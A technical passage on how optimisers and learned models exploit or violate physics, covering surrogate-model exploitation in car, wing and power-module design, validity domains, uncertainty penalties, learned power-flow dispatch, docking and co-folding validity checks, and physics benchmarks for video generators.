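For one car, the surrogate predicted a drag force of 154 N at 40 m/s. With an air density of 1.25 kg/m³ and a reference area of 2.37 m², the drag coefficient is

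154/(½ × 1.25 × 40² × 2.37) ≈ 0.065

*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* (Fan, Bin and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.278 from a flow simulation of a representative sedan, more than four times as much.

The only hard constraints were limits on the 20 shape variables, and the car satisfied them all. However, 16 of the variables were close to a limit, at a distance of no more than 5% of their allowed range. If designs were drawn evenly and independently over the allowed ranges, each variable would have a 10% chance of being that close to a limit, and the chance that 16 or more would be is about 3 in 10 trillion. The car data consist of 12,000 simulations, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly contain no design with so many variables near their limits.

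*ShapeBench* has a diagnostic suite for such cases. It applies fixed rules to the design, then passes the results and images of the flow to a language model, which writes an overall assessment. The car passed all six feasibility checks and all four aerodynamic checks. One aerodynamic check accepted any drag coefficient from 0 to 1.5. Another tested whether pressure drag and friction drag add up to the total, which they did exactly. That check could not fail if the program had computed the total from those two parts.

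Only the three geometry checks raised warnings, which were for variables near their limits, large combined angles, and large changes to the car's overall size. The language model, which also had the images, rated the risk of surrogate exploitation as high and the car's physical credibility as low.

*ShapeBench* could not measure the error in the predicted drag because it had no flow solver for the cars. The training simulations had used software with a restricted licence, and only their stored results were available. The evidence that the optimisers exploited errors in the learned model is therefore indirect, though strong. All the optimisers produced drooping rears, so switching from one to another would not have solved the problem.

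### Errors that engineers could measure

For wing sections, *ShapeBench* could check the surrogate, a neural network called NeuralFoil, against the airflow program XFoil. In one task, minimising drag over several flight conditions, the two programs' values differed by at most 2.67% for each method's best designs.

Another task maximised the ratio of lift to drag at a single condition. The gap was about 9% for the best design and up to about 18% for some designs that the search explored. Opposite errors in lift and drag compound in the ratio. If predicted lift is 4% too high and predicted drag is 4% too low, the predicted ratio is about 8% too high (1.04/0.96). A search that maximises the ratio favours designs with this combination of errors. The search also reached designs at the edge of the region where NeuralFoil's confidence is high. Both tasks used the same surrogate, so a single accuracy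 figure does not show how much its errors will distort a particular search.

*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design*, the power-module study, allows a sharper comparison because the same search used one accurate surrogate and one poor one. The design variables were three layer thicknesses and the choice of ceramic. Each simulation took about 2.9 hours, and the database held 60 designs, 48 of them used for training. On the other 12, the two surrogates explained about 99% of the variation in warpage (how far the module bends) but only about 31% of the variation in ceramic stress.

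In simulations of 13 of the selected designs, the predicted warpage was always within 1.1% of the simulated value. The stress surrogate underestimated the stress for most of them, especially the designs selected for the lowest stress. It predicted about 9.6 MPa for these, lower than the 10.55 MPa of the best design in the database, but the simulator gave about 13 MPa.

Most of the best designs in this search had at least one layer within 1% of a thickness limit, where the data were sparsest. But the warpage surrogate was accurate at those limits, so distance from the data was not enough to cause a large error unless the surrogate also described the behaviour there poorly. The stress figures are only indicative because the computed stress changes with the mesh.

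### Policies trained inside a learned model

An optimiser can also exploit a learned model that predicts motion. A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to each action, so a policy can practise inside it. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy this way for a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters. The policy found movements that kept the monsters in the learned model from firing at all. With the least random version of the model, the policy survived for an average of about 2,090 time steps in the model but only about 190 in the actual game, slightly fewer than a policy that moved at random.

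Small errors can grow over such a run because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If every step increases the error by 10%, a 1 mm error grows to 2.6 mm after 10 steps and to about 117 mm after 50. Ha and Schmidhuber made their model's predictions more random, so that the policy could no longer rely on one exact response. The policy's average survival in the actual game then rose to about 1,090 steps.

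Later systems trained this way are much more capable. In 2025 Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap reported that their agent Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in the game Minecraft after training only on recorded play and inside a learned model. Its training penalised departures from behaviour learned from the recordings, which discourages the agent from entering situations absent from the model's training data.

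Using the known laws of motion leaves less for the network to learn. In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) optimised a small glider's wing together with its flight path. They kept the standard equations of rigid-body motion and used NeuralFoil only for the wing's lift, drag and turning moment. The search still exploited the network's errors when they let it leave the region where the network was reliable.

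### Validity domains

A validity domain is the region of designs in which engineers trust a surrogate, and they can add it to the problem as a constraint. The simplest domain is a box, which limits each variable separately, but a box may give little protection, as the cars show. If a surrogate with two variables is trained on the designs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the box around them includes the corner (1, 1), although no training design combines high values of both variables.

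The convex hull of the data excludes that corner. It contains every weighted average of the training designs:

x = Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ, with all λᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ λᵢ = 1

For the three designs, this gives the triangle x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. The conditions are linear, so many optimisers can enforce them exactly. Donato Maragno and colleagues use this domain in *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning*, which covers problems where some constraints are models fitted to data.

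A hull can be too large. If the training designs form a ring, the hull includes the empty middle, so Maragno and colleagues also divide the data into clusters and use a separate hull for each one. A hull can also be too small when there are many variables. It includes a corner of the box only if that corner is itself a training design, and a box with 20 variables has 1,048,576 corners. Even if all 12,000 car simulations had been at corners, the hull would have included only about 1% of the corners.

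Distance-based domains measure how far a design is from the data. The Mahalanobis distance takes account of variables that normally change together. Suppose two standardised variables have a correlation of 0.9. The squared distance of a design (a, b) from the average is then

(a² − 1.8ab + b²)/0.19

The design (1, 1) follows the usual pattern and has a distance of about 1.03. The design (1, −1) is at the same Euclidean distance from the average but breaks the pattern, so its distance by this measure is 4.47.

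Fan and colleagues compute such distances from the surrogate's internal description of a car rather than from its raw coordinates. Before the search begins, they measure a new car's distance to the nearest car in the database, its average distance to the five nearest, and the similarity of its direction in the internal space. The car counts as familiar if it passes at least two of these three tests. They set the thresholds by leaving out each car in the database in turn and comparing it with the others. A sedan from outside the database failed, so they simulated 150 variants of it and used 120 of them to adapt the surrogate.

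Some surrogates estimate their own reliability. NeuralFoil returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each shape and flight condition. Affinita and colleagues require at least 0.6, but only near the conditions the glider meets on its current best flight path. Requiring it at every condition could reject a good wing because of a manoeuvre the glider never performs. After each change to the wing, they recompute the flight path and update the conditions.

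When they removed this constraint in a task that required landing in a short distance, the predicted cost fell by a further 17%, from 192 to 160, but the confidence dropped almost to zero. The resulting wing section was 33% as thick as it was long, and its upper surface crossed its lower surface, so no object could have that shape. XFoil failed to find a solution at 92% of the conditions near the flight path. At the rest, the surrogate's median error was 13%.

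With the constraint, the confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5%. The comparison covers only two wings on one task, and its reference, XFoil, is itself an approximation. But it does show that the apparent 17% saving depended on leaving the region where anyone could check it.

A measure of confidence is also a model, so a search can exploit its errors too. If the confidence is wrongly high for some strange shape, that shape will satisfy the constraint. The risk is greatest when the search pushes confidence down to the threshold. In the glider test, the final confidence was well above the threshold.

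### Uncertainty penalties

A validity domain either accepts or rejects a design, whereas an uncertainty penalty lowers its score gradually. A common method trains several surrogates from different random starting points and measures how much their predictions disagree. The search then maximises

average prediction − β × (standard deviation of the predictions)

Suppose design A has an average prediction of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and design B has an average of 12 with a standard deviation of 3. With β = 0.5, B scores higher, at 10.5 against 9.75. With β = 1, A scores higher, at 9.5 against 9. As with the penalty weights of soft constraints, the engineer has to choose β without knowing the true errors. The penalty also fails when all the surrogates have the same error, because their predictions then agree on a wrong value.

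In *Physics-Informed Uncertainty Enables Reliable AI-driven Design*, Xue, Ooi and colleagues (2026) measured how well disagreement between networks indicates error. They studied frequency-selective surfaces, patterned metal sheets that block some radio frequencies and let others through. Disagreement among ten networks trained on the same data had a rank correlation of 0.54 to 0.75 with the actual error, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly.

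Another measure did about as well, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75, and takes less computation because it needs only one network. It is the residual of the equation 1 + R = T, which the reflected signal R and transmitted signal T must satisfy at a thin sheet, in both their real and imaginary parts. However, a small residual does not guarantee a small error. If the true values are R = −0.2 and T = 0.8, the prediction R = −0.5 and T = 0.5 also satisfies the equation exactly, but both values are wrong by 0.3.

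These correlations come from randomly chosen test designs, but a search is not random and may reach designs for which uncertainty is less closely related to error.

Whether to avoid designs with uncertain predictions or seek them out depends on whether anyone will check the result before using it. When engineers can run new simulations, they can use uncertainty to explore beyond the data. Xue and colleagues steered the search towards uncertain designs instead of penalising them, but this alone was no better than following the surrogate's predictions.

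### Conservative training

Another approach changes how the surrogate learns, so that unfamiliar designs receive lower scores. Brandon Trabucco and colleagues proposed one version in 2021. During training, a gradient search repeatedly looks for designs that the current surrogate rates highly. The training then minimises

(error on the data) + α × (average prediction for designs found by the search − average prediction for the data)

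The added term lowers the surrogate's predictions for designs the search reaches and raises them for known designs. It is meant to keep the surrogate from overestimating designs that the search is likely to select, rather than to make it accurate everywhere.

For the straight line fitted to the ball's height, suppose the search has reached t = 2, where the line predicts 30 m and the true height is 15 m. Let the error on the data be half the sum of the two squared errors. With α = 0.5, the line that minimises the total is 16.75 + 0.5t. It predicts 17.75 m at t = 2, much closer to the true height, but it is now wrong by 1.75 m at both measured points.

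With α = 0.6, the line slopes downwards, so the search returns to t = 0, even though the ball rises after the throw and reaches 20 m at t = 1. The penalty must be strong enough to prevent the exploitation without hiding a real improvement, as it does here. The data at 0 and 0.5 s cannot determine the right α because they contain no information about the ball's later motion.

### Re-simulating the chosen designs

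Domains and penalties keep the search away from likely errors but do not correct them. For that, engineers have to simulate the designs that the search selects. In the ball example, the search using the first line selects t = 3, where a simulation gives a height of zero. A parabola through this point and the two original measurements peaks at t = 1, the correct answer. Real surrogates usually need more than one correction, because real behaviour is seldom this simple.

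The power-module study simulated the 13 selected designs, added them to the training data, retrained the surrogates and repeated the search. The stress error for balanced designs, which trade the objectives off against one another, fell from 13–17% to 1–3%. For the designs selected for the lowest stress, it fell from about 26% to about 10%. On four designs that neither surrogate had trained on, the average error fell from 14.0% to 6.7%. After a further round with eight more designs, the lowest-stress error was still just under 10%.

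Retraining removed much of the false optimism but did not find a module with lower stress. The lowest simulated stress among the selected designs was 12.86 MPa, compared with 10.55 MPa for a design already in the database. The search concentrated new simulations around designs the model had predicted poorly, which corrects those errors efficiently but does not guarantee any simulations in the best region. Part of the remaining 10% may also come from the simulator's mesh.

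Xue and colleagues used the solver during the search but did not retrain the surrogate. Each of their sheets is a symmetrical pattern of metal pixels with 45 free choices, so there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible patterns. They had simulated 10,000 of them over about two months. The search used particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of candidates moves towards good designs found so far. The two targets were to block a band of frequencies (band-stop) and to let a band through (band-pass). A run succeeded if the solver found a design with an average deviation from the target below 0.1. Each percentage below is based on 100 runs.

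| What guided the search | Band-stop success | Band-pass success | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate, with one shared best design | 10% | 0% | 35 s |
| Surrogate, without a shared best design | 28% | 99% | 36 s |
| Disagreement between networks | 24% | 99% | 390 s |
| Physics residual | 23% | 96% | 108 s |
| Disagreement, with solver checks during the search | 52% | 100% | 444 s |
| Physics residual, with solver checks during the search | 45% | 100% | 158 s |
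| Solver for every design | 79% | 100% | 1,419 s |

In the standard method, all the candidates move towards the best design that any of them has found. If that design ranks best only because of an error in its score, it keeps its place and attracts the whole group. Removing this shared attraction raised band-pass success from 0% to 99% with the same surrogate. Part of the gain probably came from giving the solver more designs to check, since these runs could offer it a different one at each of 30 steps, whereas the standard method often kept returning the same one.

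The failure on the band-pass target is surprising because more of the training designs were close to that target than to the band-stop target. Xue and colleagues suggest that the surrogate had become biased towards band-pass responses and predicted them even for unfamiliar patterns. Having many training examples close to the desired performance may therefore help little if the search reaches designs unlike those examples.

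With solver checks, the program simulated one candidate at each step and used the results to attract the others. This raised band-stop success to about half and took a tenth to a third of the time needed to simulate every candidate. The comparison does not include solver checks guided by the surrogate without an uncertainty measure, so the improvement may come more from the checks than from the uncertainty estimates, which gave no advantage on their own.

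### Combining the methods

Fan and colleagues combine a validity test with re-simulation and retraining. After checking that a car is familiar, their program works through these steps:

1. It searches the permitted changes in shape for the lowest drag that the surrogate predicts.
2. It computes the winner's Mahalanobis distance and compares it with the distances of the training cars. If at least 40% of the training cars are farther from the average, it accepts the winner without a new simulation at this stage.
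3. Otherwise, it runs a flow simulation. It accepts the design if the surrogate's error is at most 2.5% and the simulated drag is lower than that of the original car.
4. If the design fails, the program simulates more cars close to it, retrains the surrogate on the enlarged database and restarts the search.

The permitted changes are also narrower than in the *ShapeBench* task. Language and vision models use design rules to mark which parts of the car may move, in which direction and by how much, to preserve safety clearances and interior space. A design with a drooping rear would therefore have to satisfy these shape limits as well as the familiarity test.

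The resulting cars had about 4% to 10% less drag than the originals. These reductions are much smaller than a drag coefficient of 0.065 would imply, but flow simulations confirmed them. On a test car, the simulation mesh gave a drag coefficient within 0.29% of that from a much finer mesh, so mesh error is unlikely to explain the reductions. Some of the researchers work for a carmaker and a technology company.

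The exemption in step 2 is the weak point, because a design close to the average can still have a large error, for example when the training data surround an empty region. Simulating every final design removes this risk and adds only one simulation per search, which is small compared with the 450 simulations in the original database.

### Good designs outside the data

Every method that keeps the search near known designs can exclude a real improvement. For the ball, a validity domain from 0 to 0.5 s gives a maximum height of 18.75 m, but the true maximum is 20 m.

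In the power-module study, the best confirmed design for warpage bent by 245.3 μm, about 5% less than the best in the database at 257.6 μm. All three of its layer thicknesses were at their limits, which put it at a corner of the box for its ceramic. Since it was not in the database, a convex hull drawn separately for each ceramic would have excluded it. The surrogate's prediction for this design was within 1%, so excluding it would have prevented a real improvement without preventing any serious error. For stress, the same search near the same limits produced false improvements, and the engineers could not have been sure which improvements were real without new simulations.

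How much a domain constraint limits improvement also depends on how closely the domain fits the task. With the confidence constraint of Affinita and colleagues, the average glide distance still grew from 24 m to 60 m in flights recomputed with XFoil. NeuralFoil's training data covered a wide range of wing sections, so large improvements were possible inside the domain. With a small database, a similar constraint might leave little to optimise.

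*HFORD* tries to reduce the conflict before the search begins, by collecting data where good designs are likely to be. Half of its training designs come from ordinary sampling. An adaptive procedure chooses the other half so that their performance differs as much as possible from that of the designs already simulated, which pushes the data towards the limits of achievable performance. The procedure uses a surrogate to find these designs, but the electromagnetic solver evaluates every one before it enters the database, so a wrong prediction wastes a simulation without adding a false value to the training data.

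## Models that predict or generate solutions directly

Some networks skip the search and output a solution directly, such as the generator settings for a grid or the position of every atom in a protein and a drug molecule bound to it. No optimiser runs when these networks are used, so none can exploit their errors. But a prediction can be very close to the right answer and still break a physical condition, and the usual measures of accuracy do not reveal this.

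### Why an accurate answer can be invalid

Suppose a bond of length 1 joins two atoms, and the second atom is equally likely to be at (1, 0) or (0, 1) relative to the first. If a network is trained to minimise squared error and must output a single position, the prediction with the lowest expected error is the average, (0.5, 0.5). Its squared error is 0.5 whichever position is correct, while predicting (1, 0) gives an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages 1. But the average position is only √(0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.71 from the first atom, so the predicted bond is 29% too short.

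An average of valid answers is also valid when the valid answers form a convex set, as the inertial parameters of possible bodies do. But the valid positions for the second atom form a curve, and an average of two points on it lies off the curve. Averaging can also violate either-or conditions. If a battery could sensibly either charge at 10 MW or discharge at 8 MW, the average of the two schedules has it charging at 5 MW and discharging at 4 MW at the same time.

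A network can also fail when a problem has only one correct solution. Optimal solutions usually lie at some of their limits. For example, a cheap generator runs at full output, and a useful transmission line carries all it can. If a prediction is equally likely to be too high or too low, it breaks each of these limits half the time. With ten such limits and independent errors, it satisfies all ten in one case out of 1,024, however small the errors are.

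Conditions that fix a quantity exactly leave even less room for error. In the two-bus grid, the generator has to produce between 1.0093 and 1.0111 to supply a load of 1. A predicted output of 1.005 is less than 0.5% below that range, but it is too little to supply the load.

### How generative models avoid averaging

A generative model can give different answers on different runs, such as (1, 0) on one and (0, 1) on the next. Many current models for molecules use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network estimates the clean answer from the noisy one. Training with squared error still makes this estimate an average, but one weighted towards answers that are more likely to have produced the noisy version.

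In the bond example, let the noise in each coordinate have standard deviation σ, and let the noisy position be (x, y). The weight of the answer (1, 0) is then

1/(1 + exp(−(x − y)/σ²))

If x exceeds y by 0.2 and σ is 1, the weight is 0.55 and the estimated bond length is still 0.71. As the noise disappears, the model's estimate approaches a single answer. When σ has fallen to 0.2, the same difference between x and y gives a weight and a bond length of 0.993.

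This calculation assumes a perfect network. A real network only approximates the weights and takes a limited number of steps, so some error remains at the end. Training may also do little to correct physically important errors. According to *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models* (2026), the only penalty for physical invalidity in the diffusion training of AlphaFold 3 (Google DeepMind's model of molecular structures) and related models applies to certain bonds.

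The more conditions a structure has to satisfy, the less likely it is to satisfy all of them. If there are 100 independent conditions and each holds in 99.5% of samples, all of them hold in only about 61%.

### Learned power flow

Predicting a dispatch is a good test of these arguments because the constraints are explicit and a solver can supply the right answer. *ML-OPF-Bench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on grids with 30, 118 and 300 buses, with 10,000 solved examples of each problem for training and 1,000 for testing. Some methods learn only to reproduce the solver's answers. Others add penalties for broken constraints during training, and a few correct the prediction afterwards.

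In the AC tests, the network's output sets the active power of every generator except the slack generator, and the voltage at each generator's bus. A power-flow calculation then determines everything else. Power therefore balances whenever the calculation converges, but generators, voltages and lines can violate their limits. For each kind of limit, the benchmark averages the worst violation from each test case.

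An ordinary neural network had an average error in active power of 0.306% on the 118-bus grid and 3.995% on the 300-bus grid. Its worst line overload averaged only 0.5% of the line's rating on the smaller grid and 1.3% on the larger one. Most of the violation came from generators. On the larger grid, the worst reactive output exceeded its limit by an average of 0.217 units, and the worst active output by 0.216 units, which is almost 22 MW if one unit is 100 MW.

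Reactive power is probably difficult because it is very sensitive to voltage. Across a line with a reactance of 0.01, a voltage error of 0.001 changes the reactive flow by about 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 units. Penalties can also reduce one kind of violation while increasing another. On the 118-bus grid, a network trained with constraint penalties had lower reactive violations than the ordinary one (0.040 against 0.055) but higher voltage violations (0.017 against almost zero).

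Cost was even less useful than prediction error for judging whether a solution was valid. For the DC problem on 300 buses, linear regression came within 0.003% of the optimal cost, yet the worst generator was on average 0.444 units beyond its limit. Moving output between two generators with similar costs hardly changes the total cost, even if one of them cannot produce the output assigned to it.

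Two of the methods also predict reactive power directly, so accuracy and validity can be compared within the same model. On the 118-bus grid, the error of one method's direct predictions was 3.1%, and it rose to 8.4% after the power-flow calculation made the state satisfy the network equations. The calculation finds the reactive power that follows from the predicted settings, and this value may be farther from the optimum than the direct prediction.

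### Training on cost instead of solved examples

Objective-based training brings back the risk of model exploitation. When Liu and colleagues reproduced one such method for AC power flow, the network produced dispatches outside the generators' limits, with falsely low computed costs. They changed the cost calculation to push outputs back towards the limits and made the penalties adapt during training.

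The modified method still performed badly on the AC problem. On the 30-bus grid, its dispatches had an average error in active power of over 100%. They also cost 30.5% less than the true optimum, a sign that they violated constraints.

### When power itself does not balance

By contrast, the networks in *LUMINA* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2026) predict the whole state of the grid, and a scaling step keeps each output within its limits. No power-flow calculation follows, so power may not balance. The paper's violation score combines power imbalances at the buses with line overloads, adjusted for grid size.

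They gave one network, a graph transformer, the same number of training samples for five grids. It had never learned from constraint penalties.

| Buses | Solution error | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| 57 | 0.019 | 0.17 |
| 118 | 0.013 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 15.37 |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 15.64 |

From the 118-bus system to the 500-bus system, the solution error halved while the violation score rose 22-fold. The DC formula P = θ/x, where θ is the angle difference across a line and x is the line's reactance, suggests how this can happen. If x is 0.01, an error of 0.01 radians in θ changes the computed flow by one unit. A small average error in the angles can therefore cause a large imbalance wherever such lines meet.

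Penalties during training helped most of the larger models. For a network that treats buses, generators and loads as different kinds of object, they reduced the violation score on the 118-bus grid from 0.069 to 0.012. The solution error stayed at 0.0111, so measuring accuracy alone would not have shown the improvement. On the 30-bus grid, however, the same penalties increased the graph transformer's violation score from 0.007 to 0.105.

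The contrast was sharpest on grids that the networks had not seen. After training on grids with 30 and 57 buses, the graph transformer trained without penalties had the lowest solution error on the 118-bus grid, at 2.0, but a violation score of 26.3. The other network, trained with penalties, had an error of 2.8 and a violation score of 0.9.

### What it costs to restore feasibility

In *ML-OPF-Bench*, only two methods kept violations low in every test on the 118-bus grid, and both use an optimiser after the neural network makes its prediction. The DC method replaces the prediction with the nearest dispatch that satisfies the constraints. The AC method checks the prediction and solves the full optimal power flow problem if the prediction fails the check. The table gives the average time per case in milliseconds, and the AC times include the power-flow calculation.

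| Grid | DC network | DC with repair | DC solver | AC network | AC with repair | AC solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 buses | 0.4 | 1.0 | 15 | 10 | 233 | 67 |
| 118 buses | 0.5 | 4.5 | 420 | 11 | 564 | 433 |
| 300 buses | 0.5 | 11 | 3,326 | 18 | 1,553 | 14,093 |

The DC repair preserves most of the speed advantage. The AC repair removes it on the two smaller grids, where it takes longer than solving the problem without a network. Every AC prediction failed the check, so the optimiser ran every time. On the 300-bus grid, it found no solution in 108 of the 1,000 cases.

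The 300-bus result looks better for the network, but 14 seconds is slow for a grid of that size. A conventional solver took about 390 seconds on the 78,484-bus problem that Johnson and Shin cite. At that rate, 300 buses would take about 1.5 seconds, roughly as long as the repair. The computers and programs differ, so the comparison is rough, but a claimed speedup depends heavily on the solver chosen as the reference.

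Liu and colleagues also tested the trained networks on a heavily loaded version of the 118-bus grid. The ordinary network's error in the AC problem rose from 0.306% to 87%, and its most overloaded line carried on average more than twice its rating. Networks trained with constraint penalties did no better. The operating limits had changed along with the loads, but only the two repair methods received the new limits. The test therefore shows how badly a learned dispatch can fail after such a change, but it does not compare learning and optimisation on equal terms.

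### Testing the geometry of molecules

Drug designers use docking to predict how a ligand, a small molecule such as a drug, sits in the pocket of a protein. The ligand's position and shape there are called its pose. The usual measure of accuracy is the root-mean-square distance (RMSD) between the predicted and measured positions of the ligand's atoms. A prediction counts as correct if the RMSD is at most 2 Å (0.2 nanometres).

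This limit is longer than a typical carbon–carbon bond, which is about 1.5 Å. If one atom in a 25-atom ligand is 1 Å out of place and the rest are placed exactly, the RMSD is √(1/25) = 0.2 Å. The molecule would pass easily, even though the misplaced atom might have a broken bond or overlap its neighbour.

*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) therefore proposed a set of checks on the predicted structure. One group tests whether the output is still the same molecule, with the same bonds and the same left- or right-handed arrangement of atoms. The main physical checks are as follows.

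| Property | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Bond lengths and angles | Between 75% of the lowest and 125% of the highest expected value |
| Flatness of aromatic rings and double bonds | Every atom within 0.25 Å of a common plane |
| Strain | Energy at most 100 times the average of 50 relaxed shapes of the molecule |
| Distance to the protein | More than 75% of the sum of the two atoms' radii |
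| Overlap with the protein | Less than 7.5% of the ligand's volume |

The averaged bond from the earlier example, at 71% of its proper length, would fail these checks. But the limits are deliberately loose, so that almost all measured crystal structures pass. A bond 20% too short also passes, so a pose can pass every check and still be physically unrealistic.

In 2023, the checks changed the ranking of docking methods. On 85 well-known complexes, many of which the networks had trained on, the learned method DiffDock predicted a pose within 2 Å of the correct one in 72% of cases, compared with 67% for the conventional program Gold. When the pose also had to pass every check, DiffDock's success rate fell to 47% and Gold's to 64%. The rate for another network, TankBind, fell from 59% to 5.9%.

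Conventional programs have an advantage here because they penalise overlaps with the protein and usually turn a ligand only about its rotatable bonds, which leaves bond lengths unchanged. On 308 newer complexes, Gold produced accurate and valid poses in 55% of cases and AutoDock Vina, a similar program, in 58%, compared with 12% for DiffDock. Relaxing the predicted poses with a physical energy model repaired many of them, but DiffDock's success rate remained below those of the conventional programs.

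### Co-folding models

These results are from an earlier generation of networks. Newer co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, predict the shapes of the protein and the ligand together. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* cites 80.5% accuracy for AlphaFold 3 on the second version of the PoseBusters set, rising to 93.2% when the user specifies the pocket. Conventional docking with Vina reaches about 60% when given the pocket.

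Validity has improved less evenly. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaFold 3 and three similar models on 2,600 complexes released after the models' training cutoff. Even among accurate predictions, only about 70% passed all the checks. In 23.4% of all predictions, ligand and protein atoms were too close, and in 16% the ligand had the wrong handedness, which makes it a different molecule from the one requested.

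The models placed ligands much less accurately in complexes unlike their training data, but the share of accurate poses that were valid hardly changed. It was 67% for the less familiar half of the similarity scale and 72% for the more familiar half, a difference within the margin of error. Correcting the geometry left accuracy almost unchanged. A version of the Boltz-1 model that steers atoms away from bad geometry during generation fixed most of the failures, but still performed poorly on unfamiliar complexes.

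*Physically Valid Biomolecular Interaction Modeling with Gauss-Seidel Projection* (2025) reports 48% validity for AlphaFold 3 on the PoseBusters complexes and 100% for its own method, which enforces validity as a hard constraint. The perfect score is unsurprising because the method enforces the kind of condition being tested. A failed check also does not always indicate a real fault. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (2026) found accurate poses that failed because the ligand was bound to a metal ion, which brings atoms closer together than the checks allow.

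### Changing the binding site

A pose can have perfect geometry and still be physically wrong if nothing would hold the ligand in place. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested co-folding models for this error by changing the protein so that the ligand should no longer stay in its usual pose.

They began with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, bound to a protein called CDK2. Positively charged parts of the protein's binding pocket help hold the negatively charged ATP. The researchers replaced every amino acid that touches ATP with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes these attractions. AlphaFold 3 and the three other models they tested still placed ATP in the pocket in the same way. The predictions had no obvious clashes, so a check on geometry alone would have found little wrong with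 them.

In another test, they filled the pocket with 11 copies of phenylalanine, an amino acid with a bulky ring. This should have left no room for ATP, but two models still placed it entirely inside the pocket, and several predictions contained overlapping atoms. Because the models had trained on the CDK2 complex, the researchers repeated the tests on a protein complex outside the training data. Three of the four models again placed the ligand close to its original pose.

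They then applied the changes to 285 complexes with AlphaFold 3. Among predictions with a confidence above 80 out of 100, 78% were within 2 Å of the measured pose when the protein was unaltered, and 42% to 52% still were after the changes. AlphaFold 3 therefore responded to the altered pockets in some cases, but it kept more than half of the correct poses even though the changes should have removed the reason for them.

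Masters and colleagues inferred from chemistry that the ligands should leave, but did not test the altered proteins experimentally. A protein with 11 new phenylalanines might not fold into the same shape. Measured structures support their conclusion for less drastic changes. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) compared predictions with experiments on proteins that differed by a single amino acid. When the change had a strong effect, AlphaFold 3 and the newer Boltz-2 both predicted the deformation poorly.

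### Video that looks real

Video generators output motion directly, as a sequence of images, and viewers easily mistake visual realism for physical realism. Physics-IQ, a benchmark that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in 2025, measures the two separately. The researchers filmed 66 physical events, such as a row of dominoes falling, twice from each of three angles, for a total of 396 videos. A model receives the beginning of an event and has to continue it.

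The physics score compares where, when and how much things move in the generated video and in the real one. Two real recordings of the same event differ slightly, so a score of 100% means the generated video matches the real one as closely as real recordings match each other. Google's VideoPoet scored highest, at 29.5%, and OpenAI's Sora scored 10%. Yet Sora's clips were the hardest to identify when a language model that can analyse video had to pick out the generated clip from a pair.

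The task can have more than one correct answer, because a single image does not show how fast an object is moving. Later in 2025, Sand AI reported that its model Magi-1 scored 30% when it started from one image and 56% from a stretch of video. These scores are from 2025, so they do not show how well the newest generators obey physical laws.

### Whether scale will remove the violations

Some evidence suggests that better training can make invalid outputs rare. *Pearl* (2025) presents a co-folding model that produced an accurate pose for 85.1% of the PoseBusters complexes and a pose that was both accurate and valid for 84.7%. Two years earlier, most of the accurate poses from several networks had failed validity checks. Pearl's figures come from its developers and count the best of five attempts. They also do not separate the effect of more data from that of other changes to the model.

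On power grids, more training data can reduce some constraint violations much more than others. Liu and colleagues trained the ordinary network for the 118-bus AC problem on 1,000 to 35,000 examples. Its error in active power fell from 1.29% to 0.22%, and its average worst line overload fell from 1.3% to 0.2%. The reactive violation fell only from 0.098 to 0.056. If the fitted trends continued, halving the active power error would take about 3.5 times as much data, and halving the reactive violation would take about 90 times as much. The second estimate is very uncertain because the points lie far from the fitted curve.

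Larger networks were not reliably more accurate. With four layers, a network 512 units wide took nearly five times as much computation to train as one 128 units wide, but had a higher error (0.310% compared with 0.206%).

More training data may also improve predictions only for cases similar to those in the data. Boltz-2 was trained on over 25,000 more experimental structures than Boltz-1, but Škrinjar and colleagues found that this did not seem to help with complexes unlike those in the training set. The extra structures mainly increased the number of test cases that resembled the training set.

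A 2024 experiment by Bingyi Kang and colleagues shows the same distinction under controlled conditions. They trained video generators on simulated moving balls, so they knew the exact law behind every video. Larger networks and up to 3 million training videos instead of 30,000 reduced the errors for speeds within the range of the training data, but the errors remained large outside it. More variety in the training data had a clearer effect than more videos. In a separate test on combinations of objects the model had not seen together, increasing the number of training combinations from 6 to 60 reduced the share of physically wrong videos from 67% to 10%.

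A dispatch has to satisfy its limits in every case, although violations that shrink steadily with more data may become too small to matter. For DC power flow, enforcing the constraints eliminated measurable violations without a large dataset. With 1,000 training examples, the network followed by the DC repair had no measurable violations on the 118-bus grid, and its dispatches cost 0.57% more than the optimum. With 35,000 examples, there were still no measurable violations, and the extra cost fell to 0.08%.

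## Writing physical laws into a learned model

Engineers can make a neural network's predictions more consistent with a physical law by repairing them, adding the law to the training objective, choosing outputs that cannot violate it, or calculating some outputs from the others. These methods range from mildly encouraging consistency to enforcing the law exactly, but even the strictest enforces only the laws the engineer has specified.

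### Penalties

A penalty makes the law a soft constraint. Suppose the objective alone would choose x = 2, but physics limits x to 1. With a squared penalty of weight λ, the problem becomes

minimise (x − 2)² + λ max(0, x − 1)²

Above the limit, the slope of this function is 2(x − 2) + 2λ(x − 1), which is zero at

x = 1 + 1/(1 + λ)

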